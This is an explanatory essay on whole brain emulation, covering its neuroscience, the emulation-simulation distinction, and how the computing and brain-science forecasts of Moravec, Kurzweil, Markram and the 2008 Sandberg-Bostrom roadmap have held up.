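# Whole brain emulation as a forecast first path to human-level AI

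## What whole brain emulation is and why its place in the order mattered

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to create machine intelligence by scanning a particular brain in fine detail and turning the scan into a software model accurate enough to behave as that brain would have. Science fiction made the idea familiar as "uploading". Between the late 1980s and the mid-2010s, several forecasters took seriously the possibility that it would be the first path to human-level AI. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation in 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom took human-level AI to mean a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, but other authors defined it differently.

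Contrary to the forecast, the machines closest to human-level AI by 2026 were language models, which companies train on text without copying anyone's brain. No laboratory had a working emulation of even a worm's brain. Some neuroscience is needed to explain why emulation once looked like a contender.

### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a nerve cell. Branches called dendrites carry signals from other cells towards its body, and a thin fibre called the axon carries its own signal away. The neuron fires this signal, an electrical pulse called a spike that lasts about a millisecond, when its combined inputs push it past a threshold. The axon passes the signal on at a junction called a synapse, where the arriving spike usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron either more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect varies between synapses and is called the synapse's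 strength.

Synapses change with use, and new ones grow while old ones disappear. A brain learns through this plasticity, so a model with fixed connections could at best reproduce what the original brain had already learned.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Biologists published the first in 1986, for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that the fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, the mouse 70 million and the human 86 billion, and a single neuron can connect to thousands of others. A connectome alone is like a circuit diagram with many of the component values missing. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that the electron microscopes used for nearly all such maps show which cells connect but reveal little about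 the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator for an old games console reproduces the console's processor and memory in software, so it can run the original games, including ones the emulator's programmer never played. A programmer could instead write a lookalike of one game from scratch. It might match the original on screen, but only in the situations the programmer thought to imitate. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) uses "simulation" for something like the lookalike, which reproduces outward results, and "emulation" for something that also reproduces the internal causal dynamics behind them. The report, a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, established the vocabulary that most later writers use.

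They also defined the distinction mathematically. Suppose a system has a state $x(t)$, receives inputs $I$, and changes by the rule $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, with outputs $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A second system has its own state $X$, update rule $F$ and output rule $G$. It simulates the original if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from a closely matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the original if it also has $F = f$, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. That condition rules out a model whose outputs match only because someone chose $G$ cleverly.

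A brain emulation probably can't meet the strict standard, because even three neurons can behave chaotically. Two nearly identical starting states then soon drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation may behave differently from the original, as long as the original could have behaved that way.

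The same distinction separates emulating a person from imitating one. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on a person's diary. It could write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was gone. A diary holds far too little information to determine the structure of the writer's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that even a lifetime's recording of everything a person sensed and did would be enough. They estimated that such a recording would contain less than 2×10<sup>14</sup> bits, while the brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic strengths, distributed among a vastly larger number of possible connections.

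An emulation is by definition a model of a *particular* brain, but Schons expects the first human-scale models to pool data from many individuals and so to be generic, without anyone's memories or personality. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, places such a generic brain between an emulation and an AI that merely borrows from neuroscience.

### Scanning, translating and running

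Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into scanning a brain, translating the images into a model, and running the model.

Technicians would scan a dead brain by freezing it or fixing it chemically, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and imaging every slice under an electron microscope. The thinnest axons are around 50 nanometres across or less, and the experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap mostly agreed on a scanning resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

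Translation is largely a software problem. Programs line up the slices, correct for distortion and missing pieces, trace each axon and dendrite from one slice to the next, and mark the synapses. People then correct the tracing errors, a step called proofreading. The software also has to estimate how each cell and synapse behaves, as far as its appearance allows. The result is an inventory of parts, properties and connections.

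To run the model, a computer steps the inventory forward in time, updating each part according to the rule for how its state changes in response to its neighbours. The emulated brain also needs a body. In the roadmap's scheme, the brain model sends motor signals to a simulated body, a simulated environment works out the effects of the movements, and sensations are sent back to the brain model. A robot body could be used instead. Crude senses might be enough at first, but people cut off from sensation and movement show mental deficits within days, so Sandberg and Bostrom thought a body important for any long run. The spinal cord has only about 13.5 million neurons and would add almost nothing to the computing load, but an emulation given a generic cord instead of its own might spend subjective months paralysed while it adapted.

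The 2025 version of this plan, by Zanichelli and colleagues, adds a first stage of recording the brain's activity while the animal is alive, because wiring alone leaves too many of the model's parameters undetermined.

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes nondestructive scanning as one possible form of uploading and gradual replacement, in which tiny devices take over from neurons one at a time, as another. It also reports a widespread view that destructive uploading, which takes the brain apart to scan it, may be feasible first. The roadmap gives physical reasons why scanning a living brain is harder. A living brain moves, and in cats each pulse of blood shifts the tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres, while breathing shifts it by more. X-rays strong enough to resolve the tissue would injure it. Magnetic resonance imaging would not, but the diffusion of water in living tissue limits its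 resolution to about 7.7 micrometres, over a thousand times coarser than the 5 nanometres required. Gradual replacement needs the same information and also requires splicing working parts into a live brain, so anyone who could do it could already have scanned a brain by taking it apart.

If scanning destroys the brain, it becomes more pressing to ask whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person, which Chalmers treats as separate questions. The forecasts could mostly set both aside, because an emulation that did a person's work would change the economy whatever the answers.

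### Copying without understanding

Whole brain emulation depends on Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that emulating a brain requires a database of its low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. They proposed that one does not need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is, or how intelligence arises from it. The economist Robin Hanson had made the same point earlier in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), comparing emulation to moving software to a new machine, which requires knowing the language it was written in but not how the program works.

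This has happened on a very small scale. A group called Visual6502 stripped the casing from a processor of the family used in the Apple I and an early Atari console, photographed the silicon, and worked out the wiring of its 3,510 transistors with a mix of software and manual work, much as connectome builders do. The reconstruction runs *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, then studied it with the standard methods of neuroscience. They disabled the transistors one at a time and found that disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games they tried, disabling any of another 1,565 made no difference, and disabling others stopped only some of the games. The transistors do simple jobs that a particular game happens to need, such as helping to add two numbers, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Although the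 copy worked perfectly, the analysis gave no real account of how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording meant this as a warning to neuroscientists, but it also shows that a system can be copied without being understood. It is less clear how far this applies to brains. The Visual6502 team knew exactly what a transistor does. Neurons are noisy and far more complicated, they come in hundreds of types, and nobody can yet infer a neuron's input-output behaviour from an image of it. So under the hypothesis, researchers would not need to understand the brain as a whole, but they would still need to understand a great deal about its parts, at whatever level of detail turns out to matter. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that researchers would also need some grasp of brain function to know which data to collect and to tell whether an emulation was working.

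If the hypothesis holds, emulation has a specification, which AI research lacked in 2008. The brain to be emulated already exists, so researchers can ask how many slices, bytes and operations the job would take. Sandberg and Bostrom thought extrapolations of existing technology might achieve emulation, but they saw no clear measure of how far AI was from success. A draft posted to the forum LessWrong, *Intelligence explosion analysis draft 2 snippet 1*, described emulation as largely an "engineering" problem and therefore more predictable than other kinds of AI.

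A commenter on the draft objected that extrapolation makes the latest plausible date for emulation more predictable but does much less for the earliest. The objection seems right, and it matters for the race because knowing emulation's latest date is little help in predicting which path will finish first when nobody can date the other one. In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom gave another reason for caution. They called the tasks specific to emulation, such as handling brain tissue in bulk or inferring a synapse's behaviour from its image, the hardest to forecast. These tasks had few researchers and weak funding, whereas computing power had a mass market and a long trend to project. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on brain emulation.

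### The rival paths and what depended on the order

The main rival to emulation was de novo AI, meaning AI that people design or train without copying any particular brain. Bostrom's 2014 article split this into a mathematical route from first principles and a brute-force route that uses computing power to compensate for missing insight. Language models are de novo AI, though their networks draw partly on neuroscience. Brain-inspired AI, which Bostrom called neuromorphic, would use principles from the brain but ignore most of the biological detail. The remaining path was to enhance biological people, for instance through genetic engineering. Bostrom thought this might be the most attractive path, though an indirect one, since smarter people would presumably build thinking machines sooner. His book of the same year also discussed brain-computer interfaces and better networks and organisations,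 according to the online *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*.

Forecasters cared about the order because they expected whichever technology came first to shape everything after it, beginning with the economy. Hanson pointed out that an upload can be copied with its training intact. If one uploaded contract lawyer is willing to make copies of itself that work for low pay, the wages of contract lawyers fall to about that level, and many of the world's contract lawyers may soon be copies of one person. By contrast, Hanson compared having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, and thought their owners would have hardly any reason to work.

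Whether an emulation is "loyal" matters for safety as well as economics. An emulation starts with the values of the person scanned, good or bad, but a de novo AI has whatever values its makers manage to give it, and Eth thought specifying human values for a machine would be extremely hard. Eth also expected the order to affect the speed of change. A de novo AI might improve its own code very quickly, while an emulation would inherit the brain's tangled architecture, which is hard to improve.

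The order could also determine whether the slower technology was developed at all. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that if AI arrived first, some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulating brains would disappear, although powerful AI might also speed up the neuroscience needed to do it.

### Feasible, first, and better first

Writers on emulation often run together three claims that need different evidence.

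The claim that emulation is feasible is about brains and instruments, and it doesn't include a date. It requires that computers can reproduce what matters in brain activity, and that detail below some level can safely be left out. Schons now thinks it plausible that people alive today will see a human brain model running, and offers the late 2040s as an optimistic guess, with error bars of another 20 to 50 years.

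The forecast that emulation would come *first* compares it with other paths to human-level AI, so it depends as much on progress in AI as on neuroscience. The success of language models is strong evidence against that forecast, but it doesn't make emulation any more or less feasible. In a 2014 article, Bostrom described emulation as needing no deep theoretical breakthrough, but also wrote that nobody knew which path would succeed first.

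The view that emulation *should* come first is a judgement about safety. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) reported an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be the safer way into advanced AI. The poll reflects what a self-selected group hoped for and is not evidence of what would happen. In a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon asked whether people could *make* emulation come first, which suggests doubt that it would do so unaided. Agreeing that emulation would be safer does not settle what to fund. Eth argued for getting emulation before de novo AI, but warned that the same research might produce brain-inspired AI instead, which Bostrom had ranked as the most dangerous of the three.

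## Forecasts from computing trends and brain reverse-engineering, 1988 to 2013

The earliest of these forecasts came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who both knew more about computers than about brains. Each estimated how many operations a second a human brain performs, then extended the historical trend in computing power per dollar to predict the year when an affordable machine would match that speed.

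Computing trends only indicate when the hardware will be available. A forecast of human-level AI also needs a reason to expect the software by then, and Moravec and Kurzweil gave different ones. Moravec expected AI researchers to find the programs as faster machines became available. Kurzweil expected scientists to get the methods by reverse-engineering the brain, which makes the date of AI depend on progress in neuroscience.

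### Moravec's estimate from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's, because roboticists had already written programs that do a similar job to the retina. About a million fibres leave the retina in the optic nerve, and each signals edges or movement in one patch of the image roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes about 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10<sup>8</sup> MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

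Moravec offered two cross-checks on his estimate of the brain's computing power, neither very strong. The first assumed that each of the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses stores about a byte, which was a guess. The brain would then hold 10<sup>8</sup> megabytes, and because computers have historically had about one megabyte per MIPS, that corresponds to about 10<sup>8</sup> MIPS. The second check used Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS. This fits the estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction.

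The step from retina to brain is the least certain, since other tissue may do quite different work per cubic millimetre. Even the size ratio is unclear. In *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Merkle scaled a similar retina calculation by the number of neurons and got 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, because estimates of the number of neurons in the brain then ranged from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup>. Moravec had also scaled by neurons in the 1980s, and his figure rose tenfold when he switched to volume. However, if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error shifts the forecast date by only five years.

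Moravec's figure was meant for efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does without modelling the neurons, not for an emulation. It allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions a second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s his adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec thought it lacked computing power. In the 1998 paper he argued that AI performance tends to rise as fast as researchers get better hardware, and that AI relies more on learning as machines grow. He imagined large computers at a factory processing big training sets under human supervision, and the results being copied to many cheaper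 machines. Companies now train and deploy language models in much the same way.

In his 1998 paper, Moravec forecast suitable cheap hardware for the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he expected machines of that power to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050, which left time to develop the software. The Foresight Institute later suggested that the key discovery in AI might come after the processing power to run a human-level mind had become cheap and plentiful.

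### Kurzweil's estimate from the synapses

Kurzweil counted the brain's parts instead of the work they do. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (1992), Kurzweil took 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 10<sup>3</sup> connections each, all operating at once, and allowed about 200 calculations a second per connection:

$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} \times 200 = 2 \times 10^{16}$$

Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's, mostly because Kurzweil counted the computation done by every connection, while Moravec estimated how much a well-written program would need to get the same result.

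Kurzweil started from the Ricoh RN100, a specialised neural computer that handled 128 million connections a second, about 150 million times too few to match the brain. He argued that every 18 months, Moore's law would double both the number of computing elements in such machines and the speed of each, quadrupling their power. By his estimate, a personal neural computer would match the brain's speed in 2012 and its memory in 2019.

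By 2008, when Scientific American published *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*, Kurzweil was assuming a doubling every year and expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020. He also wrote that the average personal computer would equal 1,000 brains by 2029. That figure is hard to reconcile with his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. The forecasting group AI Impacts reconstructed the book's argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In that reconstruction, $1,000 buys about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second in the early 2030s, which equals five brains by Kurzweil's own estimate of the brain's computing rate.

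The AI researcher Dettmers (2015) objected that Kurzweil had never updated his 2005 estimate of the brain's computing power. Neuroscientists had since found that the connections between neurons process information themselves instead of acting as passive cables, and Dettmers estimated that this raised the brain's computing power by many orders of magnitude. Assuming that knowledge doubles every year, Dettmers also calculated that people in 2005 had about 0.1% of the neuroscience knowledge of 2015. That figure deserves little weight, because there is no unit for measuring knowledge. The finding about connections is a good objection to an estimate made by counting the brain's parts, and it would matter a great deal to anyone trying to copy a brain. It weakens Moravec's estimate much less, because that estimate depends on what the tissue accomplishes.

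### Reverse-engineering as the source of software

Kurzweil agreed that fast hardware would not be enough. In the 2005 book he expected that within two decades scientists would understand in detail how every region of the human brain works. He expected effective software models of human intelligence to follow by the mid-2020s, and a machine to pass the Turing test, his working definition of human-level AI, by the end of that decade. In the test, judges converse by text with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which.

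According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil argued that brain-scanning resolution was doubling every year, that databases of brain data were doubling about as fast, and that working models followed closely behind the data. AI Impacts replied that this shows at most that understanding grows quickly. Kurzweil never measured how much understanding was needed or how many years it would take, so his argument gave no reason to expect the software to arrive at the same time as the hardware.

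His favourite precedent was the Human Genome Project, which had looked hopeless at the sequencing speeds of its early years but finished on time. The comparison works reasonably well for mapping the brain, because a genome has a known number of letters and a brain has a definite number of synapses, so progress can be measured as a fraction of the total. It doesn't extend to understanding how a brain region works, because nobody can say what fraction of that has been achieved.

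Kurzweil distinguished two uses of brain scans. In 1992 he described scanning parts of a brain to learn the general pattern of its connections, then designing artificial networks on similar lines, for which the exact position of each nerve fibre would matter little. He said it would be harder to map one person's brain completely and re-create it, memories included. This second project is whole brain emulation, and Kurzweil (2000) used 2035 as the year for an entity that would act as if it were Ray Kurzweil. Like Sandberg and Bostrom later, he thought that copying a brain would require understanding its local processes but not necessarily the whole.

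Kurzweil expected brain-inspired AI by 2029 and copies of individuals some years later, so he did not expect emulation to come first, although people often associate him with uploading. The two forecasts are easy to confuse because both depended on better scanning.

Kurzweil also came to expect less from the scans over time. In an interview with Fortune (2013), he said the whole neocortex, about 80% of the human brain, runs the same algorithm in some 300 million repeated modules of roughly 100 neurons each. He acknowledged that this contradicted the view in much of neuroscience that different regions use different algorithms. If he was right, researchers needed to work out one module and how modules combine, a far smaller job than understanding several hundred regions.

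### Markram's ten-year promise

The neuroscientist Henry Markram directed the Blue Brain Project, which began at the Swiss university EPFL in 2005 and had simulated elements of a rat's brain by 2009. In July 2009 he told the TED Global conference in Oxford that building a human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years", Fildes reported for the BBC in *Artificial brain '10 years away'*. Markram added that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to TED to give a talk.

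Markram wanted the model mainly for research into mental illness. He promised a simulation of a generic human brain, so even complete success would not have emulated a particular person. According to New Atlas, the project's next stage was the neocortical column, a small block of cortex that Markram's group had spent 15 years analysing. A rat's column has on the order of 10,000 neurons. To grow from that to the human brain's 86 billion in ten years, the model would have to double in size about every five months, and the data needed to build it would have to grow at the same pace.

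In *Mind over matter*, an earlier Boston University article, Markram recalled that the press and the research community called the goal "complete B.S." when he announced it. At that point he thought the project would probably "outlive all of us" and might not finish in anyone's lifetime. Nothing the project had published by 2009 seems to justify shortening that to ten years.

### How the hardware dates fared

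In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, which is a doubling roughly every 16 months. Doubling every year, as he had assumed, would have given a factor of about 260,000.

A rough calculation converts this into dates. Moravec mentioned in *Rise of the Robots* that Apple's new iBook, a 1999 laptop, cost $1,600 and ran at over 500 MIPS, or about 3×10<sup>8</sup> instructions a second per $1,000. If computing power per dollar doubled every 16 months from then on, $1,000 would buy between 4×10<sup>13</sup> and 8×10<sup>13</sup> operations a second by 2023, depending on how inflation is treated. The last column of the table applies the same rule to each forecast.

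| Forecast | Target | Date forecast | Date at a 16-month doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second for $10,000 | 2020 to 2030 | About 2015 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> for about $1,000 | 2020s | About 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | 2×10<sup>16</sup> in a personal neural computer | 2012 | About 2035, if it costs $1,000 |
| Scientific American, 2008 | 2×10<sup>16</sup> for $1,000 | About 2020 | About 2035 |

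These figures are loose because an instruction on a 1999 laptop and a low-precision multiplication on a modern AI chip are not the same amount of work. Still, Moravec's dates look good, and Kurzweil's date for a $1,000 machine looks about 15 years too early. Kurzweil did better on supercomputers. He expected one to match the brain by about 2010, and IBM's Sequoia reached a peak of 2×10<sup>16</sup> operations a second in 2012.

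The price threshold mattered less than either man thought. Moravec argued in 1998 that nobody would dedicate a $20 million computer to making one artificial human when real ones were plentiful, so AI would have to wait for machines costing about $1,000. Companies have since spent far more than $20 million training a single language model, which they can do because the trained model serves millions of users. Moravec himself had noted that a machine's learning can be copied.

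### How the brain-science dates fared

Forecasts about reverse-engineering the brain have a much worse record. Two decades after Kurzweil's 2005 book, neuroscientists still did not have a detailed understanding of how every brain region works. Markram's deadline passed in 2019, and neither Blue Brain nor the larger Human Brain Project that grew out of it had produced a working model of a human brain. In 2008 Kurzweil expected complete maps of the human brain's computationally relevant features, and machines built from them, by the third decade of the century. Neither the maps nor the machines exist yet, though that decade has four years left.

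In 1992 Kurzweil thought magnetic resonance imaging would eventually resolve the vesicles that hold a synapse's chemical messengers, which are about 40 nanometres across. Sandberg and Bostrom put the limit of its resolution in living tissue at 7.7 micrometres, which is nearly 200 times too coarse. Kurzweil's other noninvasive method was to send microscopic robots through the brain's capillaries, and in 2008 he thought such robots were at least a couple of decades away.

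### Whether a right date excuses a wrong mechanism

Kurzweil has forecast since 1999 that a machine will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. In his 2024 book, he points out that a 2018 survey of AI experts gave an aggregate date of around 2060 for human-level machine intelligence. The consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had come down to 2029 by May 2022. With three years left, Kurzweil's date looks far better than the survey's.

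Kurzweil's explanation of how AI developed has since changed. In the 2024 book he writes that researchers devised artificial neural networks before anyone understood in detail how biological ones are organised, and that the approach languished until the mid-2010s, when computing power and training examples became cheap enough. He still describes deep learning as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, and the networks did borrow some early ideas from neuroscience. But his 2005 argument required scanning brains and decoding their methods, and nobody obtained a language model that way.

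Kurzweil arguably deserves credit for identifying computing as the input that mattered. If a lack of cheap computing was the main thing holding AI back, several approaches would have become practical at about the same time, and a forecaster could get the date right without knowing which would succeed. He also published a specific year and kept to it for a quarter of a century while most experts thought it absurdly early.

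However, the date rested on two premises, and the one about neuroscience failed. The hardware premise held only approximately, since the $1,000 machine was well behind schedule. Some of the agreement between forecast and outcome must therefore come from luck or from errors that cancelled out. Many people have published dates for human-level AI, so someone was bound to be close. The predicted route to human-level AI also matters to anyone acting on a forecast. A funder who believed Kurzweil's account in 2005 would have put money into brain scanning and missed the work that led to language models.

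Kurzweil deserves credit for the date and for insisting on the importance of computing power, but very little for the neuroscience. If brain science had stopped in 2005, language models would probably still have arrived at about the same time, whereas his argument implies that human-level AI would have been delayed, perhaps indefinitely.

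## The 2008 engineering roadmap and how its numbers have held up

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated the computing power needed to copy a brain at a range of levels of biological detail, because nobody knew how much detail the copy had to include. Moravec and Kurzweil each used a single estimate of the brain's speed to work out when a cheap computer would match it. The roadmap gave a date for most of its levels, which makes it easier to check than most forecasts about emulation.

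The roadmap grew out of a Future of Humanity Institute workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007, attended by specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology. Hanson and Merkle took part. Several participants had already written about emulation, so their shared opinions are not a neutral sample of neuroscientists' views. The workshop left out economics, ethics and personal identity to focus on engineering.

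Sandberg and Bostrom adopted Nick Szabo's rule that anyone designing a technology that doesn't exist yet should list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them. They followed it fairly well, and most of the criticisms below use numbers or doubts that they published themselves.

### What would count as success

The roadmap's least ambitious goals are a "parts list" of everything in the brain at some size scale, a complete three-dimensional scan, and a database that combines the two. None of these is an emulation. A "functional" emulation would have to run and produce basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness. A "species-generic" emulation would show the full range of behaviour typical of its species and learn as well as a normal member. An "individual" emulation would resemble one particular brain more than any other and keep most of its memories and skills.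 If the original was an animal, someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise the emulation.

They also defined three higher goals, which were filling a human social role such as a job, being conscious, and being the same person as the original. They set these aside as poorly understood and hard to measure. The roadmap therefore has no date for an emulation that can do a job, which is the criterion for human-level AI that matters economically. This omission is probably minor, because a species-generic human emulation could learn whatever a person can learn, so an employer could presumably train it.

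### Eleven levels of detail

The neuroscientist John Fiala introduced the list of levels at the workshop. Each level down the table adds detail to the one above. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations a second, or FLOPS, that Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulating a human brain would need at each level.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | Unknown |
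| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | Unknown |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons and the changing state of synapses | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 5 | Electrophysiology: voltages, currents and ion channels in each small section of a neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> |
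| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 10 | Random movements of single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | Unknown |

A model near the top of the table needs little computing, but the programmer must already understand what a brain region does. Models nearer the bottom use simpler physics but need far more computing.

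In an informal poll, most participants thought emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about simpler models. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, until experience showed what could be left out. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what makes one brain different from another, and that a full account probably required level 6 or lower. The poll recorded the opinions of about a dozen people, and the rest of the roadmap depends heavily on it because moving from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the computing requirement by ten million.

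The scanning resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres follows from the same choice, since levels 4 to 6 all include every synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a full electron-microscope map at a similar resolution would take up about 10<sup>21</sup> bytes, or one zettabyte. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online overview of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives a similar figure of 1 to 1.4 zettabytes. The world's entire digital storage in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes. A project could store much less than the raw total by compressing the images heavily or discarding them once it had traced the neurons.

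### Scale separation

An emulator for an old games console can ignore the electric currents in the console's chips, because the currents affect the game only through the bits they represent. This is an example of scale separation, in which small-scale events influence the larger scale only through a few summary quantities, so a model of the larger scale can omit the other small-scale details. A physicist can likewise predict how a laser's light builds up without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, since small eddies keep altering the large-scale flow.

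Emulation requires a cut-off of this kind somewhere between the atom and the whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that it might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule for signal strength could replace the detailed chemistry, or between individual molecules and their concentrations. They thought it less likely that a model could use small columns of cortex as its basic units. If the brain has no cut-off, a model at any practical level will diverge from the real causes of behaviour, and they accepted that this would make emulation infeasible.

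"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" cites an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron in an animal's brain could influence the animal's decision about what it sensed. This is a good reason to distrust models that average over groups of neurons. It is only weak evidence against the scale separation that a level 4 model relies on, because such a model contains every neuron and could in principle reproduce the effect.

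Researchers could find out how much detail an emulation needs by modelling the same piece of tissue at several levels and identifying the point at which extra detail no longer changes what the tissue computes. The model must reproduce the functions that matter, but it needn't predict every spike. The necessary level of detail is the roadmap's most important assumption, and in 2025, seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still described it as a central unresolved question. The details they say might matter include specific proteins, direct electrical junctions between neurons, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and the chemicals that adjust the behaviour of whole circuits.

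### From worm to human

Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into two phases. In the first, researchers would decide how much detail an emulation needs and build test cases from tissue whose workings they already knew, so that they could check their methods. They would also have to show that a scan alone reveals how each part behaves. The phase would end with a largely automated pipeline that turned a tissue sample into a working model.

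The second phase would apply the pipeline to larger and larger brains, starting with a worm such as *C. elegans*, which has the same number of neurons from one animal to the next, then a snail or an insect, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal, and finally a person. The snail or insect would be the first real test of memory. Experimenters could train the animal, scan it, and check whether the emulation still gave the trained response.

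*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* argued that no single technology had to be finished before work on the others could begin, so progress could come in many areas at once. But because the areas depended on one another, a slow one could hold back the rest by reducing their funding and the demand for their results. By 2026 nobody had completed the roadmap's first phase, although some groups had gone ahead with models of whole worm and fly brains.

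### The computing forecast

To estimate the computing needs, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of parts by the operations each part requires per time step and the number of steps per second. At level 5 they split each neuron into about 10,000 sections, called compartments, each with its own voltage:

$$10^{15}\ \text{compartments} \times 10^{3}\ \text{operations} \times 10^{4}\ \text{steps a second} = 10^{22}$$

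They then extended two price trends. Computing per dollar had grown about tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary "commodity" computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. The table gives the earliest year in which, by their estimate, $1 million would buy enough computing to run a human brain in real time.

| Level | FLOPS | Commodity trend | Supercomputer trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, spiking neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2042 | 2019 |
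| 5, electrophysiology | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6, small molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2087 | 2044 |

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are enough, and that models of simple mammals should be possible one or two decades earlier. The commodity column doesn't support the human forecast at $1 million, since it puts level 5, the electrophysiological level, in 2068. A project willing to spend $1 billion on its computer would, by the roadmap's estimate, get there 19 years sooner, in 2049. The human forecast therefore depends on either the faster trend or a very large budget.

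Two of the roadmap's totals don't match their inputs. For level 4 it lists 10<sup>15</sup> connections, 10 operations per step and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to 10<sup>19</sup>, ten times the printed figure. For level 5 it gives 1,000 operations per *millisecond* for each compartment, which would make the total 10<sup>21</sup>, a tenth of the printed figure. Neither error matters much because, as with Moravec's estimate, a tenfold error moves the date by only about five years.

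### A price that doesn't match

The supercomputer column has a larger problem, which shows up when one works out the date for level 4 from the formula in the roadmap's appendix. Sandberg and Bostrom started from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that cost about $100 million and ran at 1.026×10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS in 2008. That is 10.26 million FLOPS (MFLOPS) per dollar. With a tenfold improvement every 3.7 years, the formula for year $t$ is:

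$$\text{MFLOPS per dollar} = 10.26 \times 10^{(t-2008)/3.7}$$

Buying 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPS for $1 million means getting 10<sup>12</sup> FLOPS, or 10<sup>6</sup> MFLOPS, for each dollar. Solving for the year gives:

$$t = 2008 + 3.7 \times \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{10^{6}}{10.26}\right) \approx 2026.5$$

The printed date of 2019 requires starting from Roadrunner's total speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS and allowing 11.1 years for three tenfold improvements. The column therefore seems to show when a whole machine of Roadrunner's class, costing about $100 million, would reach each speed.

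A note beneath the table supports this reading. The note subtracts 11.1 years for a $1 billion project, which would put 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPS within reach in 2008. But at Roadrunner's price, $1 billion would have bought only about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS that year.

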